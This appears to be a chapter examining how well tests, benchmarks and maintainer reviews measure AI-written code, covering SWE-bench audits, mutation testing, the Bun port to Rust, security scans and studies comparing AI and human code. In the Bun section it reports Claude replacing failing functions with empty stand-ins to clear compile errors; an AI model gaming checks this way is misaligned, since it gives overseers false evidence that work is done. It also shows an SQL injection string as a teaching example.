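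The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One task was to make a tool that draws program diagrams read Python's type labels. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working solution with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that were missing from the description. For example, one pull request had fixed three problems in a mathematical function, but the task description covered only one of them. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

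The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, 362 of which OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. Because OpenAI picked tasks that its model often failed, its audit was better suited to finding false rejections than false passes. Yu and colleagues started from patches that had passed, so they could find only false passes.

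OpenAI also found that some of the tasks were in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes, so passing depended on memory as well as programming ability.

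OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that adds a list of requirements to each task to reduce false rejections. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks twice. In one review, AI agents with access to each task's code investigated it several times, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

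Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were misleading or incomplete. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The true share of broken tasks may be higher than either total, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not select.

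The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark, even if every task they failed was also broken. Weak tests would explain some of those passes, and the models may have guessed or remembered hidden requirements in others.

A few tests require a wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an AI-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. One task involved an operator meaning "is not one of". The number 3 is not in the list [5, 3.14159, 4], so the operator should return true, but the test required false. The project had originally implemented the operator incorrectly, and the benchmark had copied the old test.

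Wrong solutions that pass the tests and correct solutions that fail them partly cancel out in a benchmark score. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE. An AI judge reviewed solutions to 30 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that the tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. The sample was small, and Datacurve has an interest in criticising a rival benchmark.

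| Truly correct, of 1,000 solutions | Correct and passed | Wrong and passed | Reported score | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 152 | 68 | 22.0% | 31% |
| 800 | 608 | 17 | 62.5% | 3% |

An accurate average score doesn't mean that a user can trust a particular pass. The weak model's score is almost exactly right, yet nearly a third of its passing solutions are wrong. The strong model's passes are quite reliable, even though its score is far too low.

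### Making tests stronger

Mutation testing directly measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes small changes to a program, and the tester checks whether the tests fail on each changed version, called a mutant. The number of tests, or of lines of code they run, is a poor guide to how many faults they would detect.

Suppose version D of the ratings function, the correct one, has a suite of two tests. The empty list should return "no rating", and [5] should return 5. Together the tests run every line of D, which programmers call full coverage. The table shows what five mutants return for [5] and for two other lists.

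| Change to version D | [5] | [4, 5] | [1, 1, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Checks for a length of 1 instead of 0 | "no rating" | 4.5 | 2 |
| Rounds the average down | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Returns the first rating | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Returns the highest rating | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Returns the median (the middle value) | 5 | 4.5 | 1 |

The two original tests catch only the first mutant. Adding [4, 5] catches three more, and [1, 1, 4] catches the last. No test can catch a mutant that behaves exactly like the original, such as one that changes "length equals 0" to "length is less than 1", so somebody has to recognise that this mutant is harmless.

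Yu and colleagues used this method to build their stronger tests. They had an AI model write plausible but faulty fixes, whereas traditional tools make mechanical changes, such as replacing a plus with a minus. Their first set of new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests to run more of the lines affected by each fix raised the number only to 198. Adding tests aimed at the faulty fixes that still passed raised it to 251.

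A test suite that rejected every program would catch every mutant, so testers also need to run the suite on alternative programs that are correct. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for tests written by coding agents. It runs the tests on correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks, and counts how often they reject a correct patch or accept an incorrect one.

Property-based testing replaces expected values with general rules. For the ratings function, these could be the two mentioned earlier, that the average lies between 1 and 5 and that it stays the same if every rating appears twice. A tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs and looks for one that breaks a rule. When a long list causes a failure, many tools search for a shorter one that still causes one, which makes the fault easier to understand.

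The tool draws its inputs at random, so the formula applies to them, but not to real users' inputs. If the tool is equally likely to pick any list length from 0 to 100, it needs about 300 lists for a 95% chance of including an empty one. Both rules would also accept a function that returns the median. A stronger rule is that the average times the number of ratings must equal their sum, which is true only of the correct average when the list is non-empty.

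Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results, so nobody has to work out the expected values. EvalPlus did this with its reference solutions. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* introduces PatchDiff, which generates tests on which an AI model's patch and the human fix behave differently.

When two programs give different outputs, the difference doesn't show which program is wrong. In one task that Chong and colleagues used, a function had to return the number of elements in an object, "or 0" if its input wasn't an object. The human code returned −1 for such input. All three models wrote code to return 0, as the description required. The models' code had other faults that stopped it compiling, but a differential test against the human code would have counted even this correct choice as an error.

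### The Bun port

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used an existing test suite to check a very large amount of AI-written code. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Bun was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it had crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 instances of Claude at a time translated it into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

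Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and check its behaviour from outside, so the same suite could test both versions. On the Debian operating system, the suite has 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million checks. Compiling would have been a poor goal on its own. At one stage, Claude removed compile errors by replacing the affected functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and confirmed that the tests were really running.

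This was a good result for such a large change. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), agents moved whole projects to a different language or framework, and 252 of the 340 runs that completed the move broke existing behaviour.

The Bun suite still missed at least 19 new faults, all since fixed. Sumner explains four of them, and most of those four came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

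- Rust removes a certain kind of check from the finished product, together with any work done inside the check. One such line registered files for automatic reloading during web development, so reloading broke in the released version but worked in the developers' version.
- The Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text, while the Rust code stopped with an error.
- A temporary value of 64 stayed in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects reached the new limit and crashed.
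- Code that colours text on the screen also altered the text itself, so the package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

The first three produced errors, and only the last failed silently. Other faults may remain undiscovered, especially silent ones, which are harder to notice. The old version also had many faults that its tests didn't catch. The first Rust release, Bun 1.4, fixes 128 bugs that exist in the last Zig version.

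The suite also produced false rejections. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of a certain kind of memory. The Rust version needed less of it and read the file, so the test failed. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), a GitHub user's AI-assisted review, reports that the developers adjusted such tests shortly before the merge.

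According to the same review, nobody systematically compared the two versions' behaviour beyond the test suite. Such a comparison, called differential testing, could have caught the leftover byte and the extra "r" with the right inputs. It would also have flagged every bug that the port fixed, but it would have missed any bugs that the port copied. There was at least one of these, an off-by-one index that caused crashes only after the new limit on file names made it reachable.

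After the merge, Sumner's team began fuzzing every part of Bun that reads code or data files. About 100 billion runs have led to around 15 pull requests. Fuzzing would probably never have found "oxfmtr", because it caused no crash.

Companies that use Bun can test whether the Rust port handles their own workloads, which is a narrower question than whether the whole port is correct. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, recreated the conditions that had caused memory leaks and lost database connections in the Zig version. It found that the port handled these conditions and put it into service.

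## Code that passes its tests but is insecure or would be rejected

A program can return the right result in every test and still break its specification, because a specification usually covers more than results. The owner of an online shop expects the website to protect customers' data and load quickly, even if nobody wrote this down. The shop's developers expect a change to leave other features working and to follow the conventions of the existing code. Most test suites compare outputs with expected values, so they check little of this.

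Suppose the shop lets customers look up an order with a secret code from their confirmation email, and an AI model writes this function:

```python
def find_order(db, code):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE code = '" + code + "'"
    return db.fetch_all(query)
```

The query passes a test with a real order code, which returns the right order, and a test with an invented code, which returns nothing. But if someone types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a code, the query ends in `WHERE code = '' OR '1'='1'`. The second condition is always true, so the database returns every order in the shop. This attack is called SQL injection, after the query language SQL. A safe version puts a `?` in the query and passes the code separately, so the database treats whatever the customer typed as a value and never as part of the command.

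Testing the function on thousands of random codes wouldn't help. Random tests estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong, but an attacker needs only one bad input and looks for it on purpose.

Slow code can pass its tests too. If a page runs a separate 2-millisecond query for each product it lists, the queries take 10 milliseconds in a test shop with 5 products but 40 seconds in a real shop with 20,000.

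### What developers report

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) catalogued 87 kinds of issue, in eight categories, that developers blame on AI-written code. They collected 230 repairs on GitHub that developers described as fixing problems caused by an AI tool, and 453 exchanges in which ChatGPT or its user pointed out a mistake in the code. They also interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers.

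| Category | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 39% | A poll lists its options alphabetically, though nobody asked for that |
| Build, compile and static errors | 25% | The code calls a function that doesn't exist |
| Maintainability and readability | 12% | The code rebuilds a component that the project already has |
| User interface | 7% | The page layout is broken |
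| Configuration and infrastructure | 6% | The code needs a library that the project's settings don't list |
| Performance | 4% | A styling tool scans the whole project instead of only the web pages |
| Testing | 4% | A test expects the wrong result |
| Documentation | 4% | The instructions are misleading |

More than a third of the reports fall outside the first two categories. Some of these issues, such as the duplicated code that half of the interviewees mentioned, cause wrong results only later. Suppose an AI model writes a second copy of the shop's ratings function for a new page. Both copies are correct, so every test passes. A year later, a developer changes only one copy to ignore ratings from deleted accounts, and the two pages show different averages for the same product.

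These percentages are shares of reported issues, so they don't measure how often AI-written code has each problem. They also differ between the conversations and the repairs. Unsuitable algorithms appeared 54 times in the conversations but only 7 times in the repairs, probably because developers rarely add code to a project when its whole approach is visibly wrong. Inadequate error handling appeared once in the conversations and 12 times in the repairs. These counts are small, but they fit the evidence that error-handling faults go unnoticed until the code is in use.

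The repairs date from October 2025 or earlier, and all the conversations are with ChatGPT. Sorting the issues also involved judgement. Two researchers labelled each repair independently and initially agreed on the main category in only 65% of cases.

None of the eight categories is security, but AI-written code may still be insecure, because developers could report only the faults they had noticed. `find_order` works normally until someone attacks it, so measuring security flaws like this one requires a deliberate search.

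### Measuring security flaws

Veracode, a company that sells security tools, has tested AI-written code for security flaws since July 2025. It gives models ordinary programming tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and C#, with no instructions about security, and checks the code for four kinds of flaw. Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that the models introduced a flaw 45% of the time in the first round, which had 80 tasks.

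A year later the results had hardly changed. According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), nearly 100% of the code was syntactically valid, but only 56% passed the security check. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time. Models built for coding did no better than general-purpose ones (51% and 52%), and large models did little better than small ones (53% and 51%). Models that reason before answering did modestly better than those that don't (56% and 51%).

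The pass rate was 63% for Python but only 30% for Java. The kind of flaw matters even more, as Vonk (2026) shows in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. In July, the models avoided weak cryptography in 87% of the relevant tasks and SQL injection in 83%, so most of them would not have written `find_order` as above. They avoided cross-site scripting in only 15%. In this attack, a website displays a user's text without first making it harmless, so a small program in a product review can run in other customers' browsers.

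The difference may be because SQL injection has a standard remedy, the `?` placeholder in the query, which appears in many examples. To prevent cross-site scripting, a programmer has to know where a piece of text came from and where on a page it will appear, and a short task may not make either clear.

In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported the first substantial improvement, to an average pass rate of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest, at 73% each. The pass rates for cryptography and SQL injection rose by less than one percentage point, and the rate for cross-site scripting rose by three points, to 18%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the fourth kind of flaw, log injection, in which an attacker's text adds false entries to a program's log file.

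Veracode's October average covers 18 models, and a changing set of models can raise an average even if no single model improves. Vonk also points out that neither the October press release nor the accompanying blog post gives the number of tasks, which makes a change of a few points hard to judge. In July, coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so the 56% figure can't be an average over both groups. It must come from a different selection of models, which the press release doesn't identify.

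Veracode also has a commercial interest in the result, since the four remedies its July release recommends include its own products. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the test method is unlikely to explain the large gap between how often the code had valid syntax and how often it was secure. But the tests left out the scanning tools, reviews and repeated attempts that a careful company would add, so they don't show how much insecure code reaches customers.

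Veracode's two main figures don't measure whether the code works as intended, since a function that does nothing can still have valid syntax and no SQL injection. A pass also covers only the kind of flaw Veracode checked for, so the order page could use a safe query and still show a customer someone else's address.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

Maintainers decide which changes a project merges, so asking them is a direct way to find out whether a change meets the project's unwritten requirements. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this for its March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of repairs to open-source Python projects. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest.

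The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated grader (the sum of METR's counts for the five models), and the main comparison uses them. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check the grader. It also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. It didn't reveal who had written each patch, although a maintainer might have recognised an old one or guessed from the style. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, as in a normal review.

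The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, even though all of them were already part of the projects. They thought most of the rejected patches needed little work, and rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change. Much of the final decision therefore seems to depend on the reviewer's taste, and it would be unfair to compare AI patches with a perfect score.

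METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Based on METR's published numbers, the five models on average passed the automated grader on about 56% of the tasks, and the maintainers accepted their work on about 21%, a raw gap of 35 percentage points. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives about 31%, which reduces the gap to about 25 points. METR's exact figure for the adjusted gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

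The maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the grader, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches. The usual 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 55% to 81%. Repeating the calculation with those two values gives gaps of about 18 and 30 points, so there is still a gap, but its size is uncertain.

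### Wrong function or poor style

For a user, it matters a great deal why a maintainer rejects a patch. METR asked for a main reason and offered three choices:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't solve the problem or has bugs.
- **Other code:** the patch breaks something elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is wordy, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

If the maintainer is right, a rejection for either of the first two reasons means the grader's tests gave a false pass. A patch with poor code quality may work perfectly but make the project harder to change later.

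The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the grader, its patches had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the grader about as often as the newest Claude models but wrote code of clearly lower quality.

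METR also tried counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change. This reduced the raw gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so small objections at the end of a review explain about a third of the gap. The remaining patches needed more substantial work.

The gap also changes estimates of how long a task a model can handle. METR measured task length by how long a human would need, and estimated the length at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the grader's results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length.

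The study put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. METR suggests that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. METR also helped the models by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although many projects would insist on having tests.

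The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally accompany a review. There were very few maintainers, and one person made all the decisions for pytest. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, a difference that could reflect stricter standards at pytest or just a stricter reviewer.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR found weak signs that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

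### Grading changes by a maintainer's criteria

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, covers newer models. Maintainers write down in advance what they would require, and software applies their criteria to every attempt, rather than a maintainer reading each patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) explains the method, most of which version 2.0 keeps. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are short, so an agent has to work out many requirements from the existing code.

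The grading combines several kinds of check:

- Hidden tests check whether the change works. For open-ended tasks, an AI model first adapts the tests to details such as the function names the agent chose, which avoids one common cause of false rejections.
- The project's own commands for building the program and checking its style must succeed.
- The agent's new tests must fail on the original code. A test that passes there can't have detected the problem.
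- Limits on which files and how many lines may change prevent unnecessary edits.
- An AI model compares the code with written criteria for readability and design.

Maintainers label each criterion as a blocker, meaning they would not merge a change that fails it, or a non-blocker. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other attempt scores the total weight of the criteria it meets.

In one task, an agent had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Some warnings run over several lines. In simplified form, these are the code the maintainer required and the code that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote:

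```cpp
// Required
LOG_WARNING() << "This command removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";

// Written by the model
LOG_WARNING() << "This command removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the output could distinguish them. But the second sends only the first line through the new function. If a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, half of each long warning will still appear on the screen. This flaw was a blocker, so Opus scored zero even though its program behaved correctly. Some maintainers would surely have merged the change and corrected the line themselves.

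Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October. Compared with version 1.1, the tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and the model solutions change 89% more lines on average. The tasks include security repairs and performance improvements. Many new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

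| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Six models that scored within 11 points of each other on the old version are 28 points apart on the new one. The larger tasks and stricter criteria lowered the weaker models' scores much more. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

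Fable's score of 49.1% is the share of attempts that clear every blocker multiplied by the average score of those attempts, so it isn't the share of changes that maintainers would merge. For example, Fable would score about 49% if it cleared all the blockers in 60% of attempts and averaged 82% on them. Because the average can't exceed 100%, the share of changes good enough to merge by the benchmark's own standard is at least 49.1% and probably higher.

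The score also can't be compared with METR's results to show progress, because METR used smaller tasks, in which the human patches changed about 17 lines on average, and real reviewers whose strictness it could measure on human work. FrontierCode has the advantage of applying the same criteria to every model, but its grading is only as good as the maintainers' foresight and the AI model that judges style. Cognition, which launched the benchmark, also sells a coding agent, Devin. At launch, it planned to keep the tasks private so that models couldn't learn the answers, but this would also prevent outsiders from looking for the kinds of faults that audits found in SWE-bench.

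Cognition's own checks suggest that even merged human code might not always meet its criteria. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the model solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviews often found edge cases that the original change had missed. In one of the original changes, an AI agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers.

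## AI-written code compared with human contributions

Whether AI writes better code than the average human contributor depends on what the human has contributed. A comparison can use any of these:

- a first draft, with all of its author's mistakes
- a submitted pull request, which the author has usually tested and tidied
- merged code, which has usually passed a review as well
- a contest entry, which solves a small and precisely stated problem
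- a skilled professional's work on a set task

A study's result can depend on whether it compares drafts or merged changes. Suppose a person and an AI model each write 100 changes, and 40 of each contain a mistake. Reviewers notice 30 of the person's mistakes, and the person corrects them before the project merges the changes. A study that compares the person's merged changes with the model's drafts will find 10 faulty changes from the person and 40 from the model, although their original drafts contained the same number of faulty changes.

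The fact that code was merged is also weaker evidence of its quality than it used to be. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per 1,000 lines as in early 2024, whether or not the change showed signs of AI use. In METR's study, maintainers who reviewed human-written code that had already been merged accepted only 68% of it.

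### Functions written from the same description

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared people and AI models on more than 500,000 functions from over 17,000 GitHub projects. They had three models write each function from a programmer's description of it.

The researchers never ran the code. They counted a function as defective if a static analyser, Pylint for Python or PMD for Java, gave a warning about it. They excluded warnings about style and documentation but kept others, such as those about too many nested blocks. They counted warnings from Semgrep, a security scanner, as vulnerabilities.

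The table shows how many more defective or vulnerable functions the AI models produced than people did, on average. The totals come from an extended version of the study, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026).

| | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 285,249 | 221,795 |
| Defective functions, AI minus human | −4,000 (−1.4 points) | +22,000 (+9.9 points) |
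| Vulnerable functions, AI minus human | +5,000 (+1.8 points) | +18,000 (+8.1 points) |

The AI code had more unused variables and leftover debugging lines, while the human code had more complicated logic and poor exception handling, which are common in older projects. The AI code also had more high-risk vulnerabilities, such as passwords written directly into the code.

The extended version adds 280,518 functions in C, where the security result is reversed and human code had more of the most serious warnings. The AI functions were also much shorter, averaging 6.6 lines against 12.8 for human ones in Python, 7.8 against 14.1 in Java, and 11.4 against 26.4 in C. If an AI function and a human function of average length each trigger one warning, the AI function therefore has about twice as many warnings per line.

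Improta and colleagues suspect that the models leave out error handling, edge cases and input checks. That may be true, but the models received only the description and the function's first line, so they had no information about what the rest of the project required. The study also compares a model's first draft with code that a person had finished and kept.

The models are also old. ChatGPT's Python and Java code came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also tried the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and its code triggered defect warnings on about two-thirds of them and security warnings on about one-third. But they had picked these tasks because earlier code for them had triggered many warnings, so the rates for ordinary tasks are probably lower.

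### Fewer warnings but more wrong answers

A second study from August 2025 found far fewer statically detected bugs in AI code than in human code. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) used APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python problems with human solutions from contest and practice websites. They had GPT-4o solve its problems from the description alone, with sample solutions in the prompt, and after fine-tuning (extra training) on 240 of the problems. The study counted faults reported by SonarQube, another static analyser, as bugs.

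This table adds up the published figures for all levels of severity, in per cent.

| Difficulty | Human | GPT-4o, description only | GPT-4o, sample solutions | GPT-4o, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 89 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Interview | 83 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Competition | 95 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

These figures, which Santa Molison and colleagues call bug rates, must be each group's share of all the bugs found at that level, because each row adds up to 100%. A group with more programs would have a larger share even if its programs were no worse. APPS contains several human solutions to many of its problems, and the researchers tested the fine-tuned model on only 480 problems, so the groups may have differed a lot in size. The paper's odds ratios match these shares and have the same weakness. People's code may well have had more bugs per program, but the figures don't show how many more.

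The researchers also ran 15 programs from each group on the examples in the problem descriptions. All 15 human programs passed. Of GPT-4o's programs, 8 passed when it was given the description alone, 13 when it was also given sample solutions, and 7 after fine-tuning. The result of 13 is less impressive because the prompts with sample solutions appear to have included human answers to the same problem.

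A difference of 15 to 8 is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show that a typical person would have beaten GPT-4o. According to the paper, people may have prepared these solutions to be correct, with little attention to quality. The comparison also leaves out anyone who tried the problem and failed.

People's code can trigger more warnings and still pass more tests because a static warning usually depends on a pattern in the code's text, while correctness depends on the specification. Version C of the ratings function gives the wrong result for every list, but it contains nothing that Pylint would normally report as a bug. Version D is correct, and adding an unused variable to it would produce a warning without changing any result. In one human solution from APPS, SonarQube reported a critical issue because the program imports everything from a library and uses none of it. Deleting that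 import would clear the issue and leave the program's output the same.

Correct code may also be longer. Checks for empty lists, bad input and lost connections add branches, and each branch can trigger another warning. A function that always returns 0 is short and simple, and an analyser might report no problems in it even when 0 is the wrong result.

Some warnings predict wrong behaviour. If Pylint reports that a function reads a variable before assigning it a value, the function may well crash. But a total that mixes such warnings with ones about unused imports is a poor measure of how often a program gives the right result.

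### Issues in submitted pull requests

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 pull requests that an AI tool had co-authored with 150 that CodeRabbit attributed to people alone, all to open-source projects on GitHub. CodeRabbit counted an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI-assisted group, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 in the other group.

CodeRabbit couldn't confirm who had written the code, so it looked for signs of an AI co-author and assumed that people had written everything else. Some of the "human" pull requests therefore probably contain AI-written code. If AI code does have more issues, this mislabeling would make the measured difference too small.

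A bigger problem is that CodeRabbit's announcement does not explain how the company detected the issues, only that it sorted them with its own classification system. CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool, so the issues may be that tool's comments, and perhaps nobody checked whether they identified real faults. The company also benefits commercially from the conclusion that AI-written code needs more review.

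Many of the issues have little to do with wrong results. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI-assisted pull requests, and formatting problems were 2.66 times as common. Logic and correctness problems, the category closest to wrong behaviour, were 75% more common, and gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common.

The average may not describe a typical pull request either, because pull requests with very many issues were much more common in the AI group. For example, nine pull requests with 4 issues each and one with 72 would also average 10.8.

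CodeRabbit's announcement doesn't give the length of the pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-authored pull requests at one software company changed about 56% more lines than the others. If the lengths in CodeRabbit's sample differed by as much, the AI-assisted code would have only about 8% more issues per line.

### Three ways to count the same issues

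Suppose two contributors, P and Q, work on the same ten tasks and each submit one pull request per task. A reviewer counts the issues, and the project's owner decides which tasks are complete.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 10 | 10 |
| Lines changed | 800 | 1,600 |
| Issues | 60 | 90 |
| Tasks completed | 6 | 10 |
| Issues per pull request | **6** | 9 |
| Issues per 100 lines | 7.5 | **5.6** |
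| Issues per completed task | 10 | **9** |

P does better per pull request, while Q does better per line and per completed task. The per-pull-request and per-line results can change without either contributor writing better code. If Q splits every pull request in half, Q's average falls from 9 issues per pull request to 4.5, which is lower than P's. If P pads the code with 800 harmless lines, P's rate falls from 7.5 issues per 100 lines to 3.75, and P then does better than Q on that measure.

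The number of issues per completed task is harder to manipulate and closer to what a customer pays for, but it depends on how well the owner can tell whether a task is complete. It also weights all issues equally, so a price calculation that silently overcharges customers counts the same as a badly named variable. A better comparison would count the tasks each contributor got right and list serious faults separately.

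### AI-written code in real projects

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, studied AI-generated code that developers had kept, possibly after editing it. The researchers searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They tried to match each piece of AI code with one or two pieces of human code from the same project, in the same language and of similar length, written before the project's first known use of AI. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other parts of files, and for 7,471 whole files.

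This study counts each alert from CodeQL, a tool that searches code for faulty patterns, as a defect. The AI code had 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines and the human code had 13.56. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.51 for the AI code and 0.52 for the human code.

The AI code had fewer alerts mostly because it had fewer for unused or ineffective code, which accounted for 44.6% of the alerts in the AI code and 51.0% in the human code. Without these alerts, the rates would be about 5.6 for the AI code and 6.6 for the human code, a difference of 16% instead of 26%. Exception-handling problems, including errors that a program detects and then ignores, made up a larger share of the alerts in the AI code than in the human code.

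Improta and colleagues found more serious security warnings in AI-written code than in human code for Python and Java, but fewer for C. Mao and colleagues found the opposite in all three languages, the only ones both teams studied. The unit of measurement could explain the disagreement in C. Improta's team counted warnings for equal numbers of functions, and the human C functions were 2.3 times as long, so human code could have more warnings per function but fewer per line. This can't explain the disagreement in Python and Java, because counting per line would make the AI code in Improta's sample look even worse. The teams also used different scanners, and developers may have corrected or rejected the worst AI code before it reached Mao's sample.

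Mao and colleagues also followed the code after developers added it. In the first week there was little difference. Over 90 days, developers changed the files with AI code more often and were slightly more likely to make changes labelled as fixes. A minority of files that were changed many times accounted for most of the difference.

These extra changes are weak evidence of extra faults. The researchers selected mature human code from periods when the project's size was fairly stable, and developers probably change files less in such periods, regardless of who wrote the code. The labels could also distort the comparison, because a developer who writes "generated by ChatGPT" above a function may be more careful than one who leaves no comment.

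Once code has passed good tests, it seems to matter little for later work whether a human or an AI agent wrote it. Cuadron and Gupta compared eleven models from 2026 and found that they completed the next request about 1 percentage point less often, on average, when they started from tested agent code than when they started from human code. The largest drop was 3.6 points.

### Twice the output with no larger share of reverts

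A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the doubling happened for all developers at once, so they couldn't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company.

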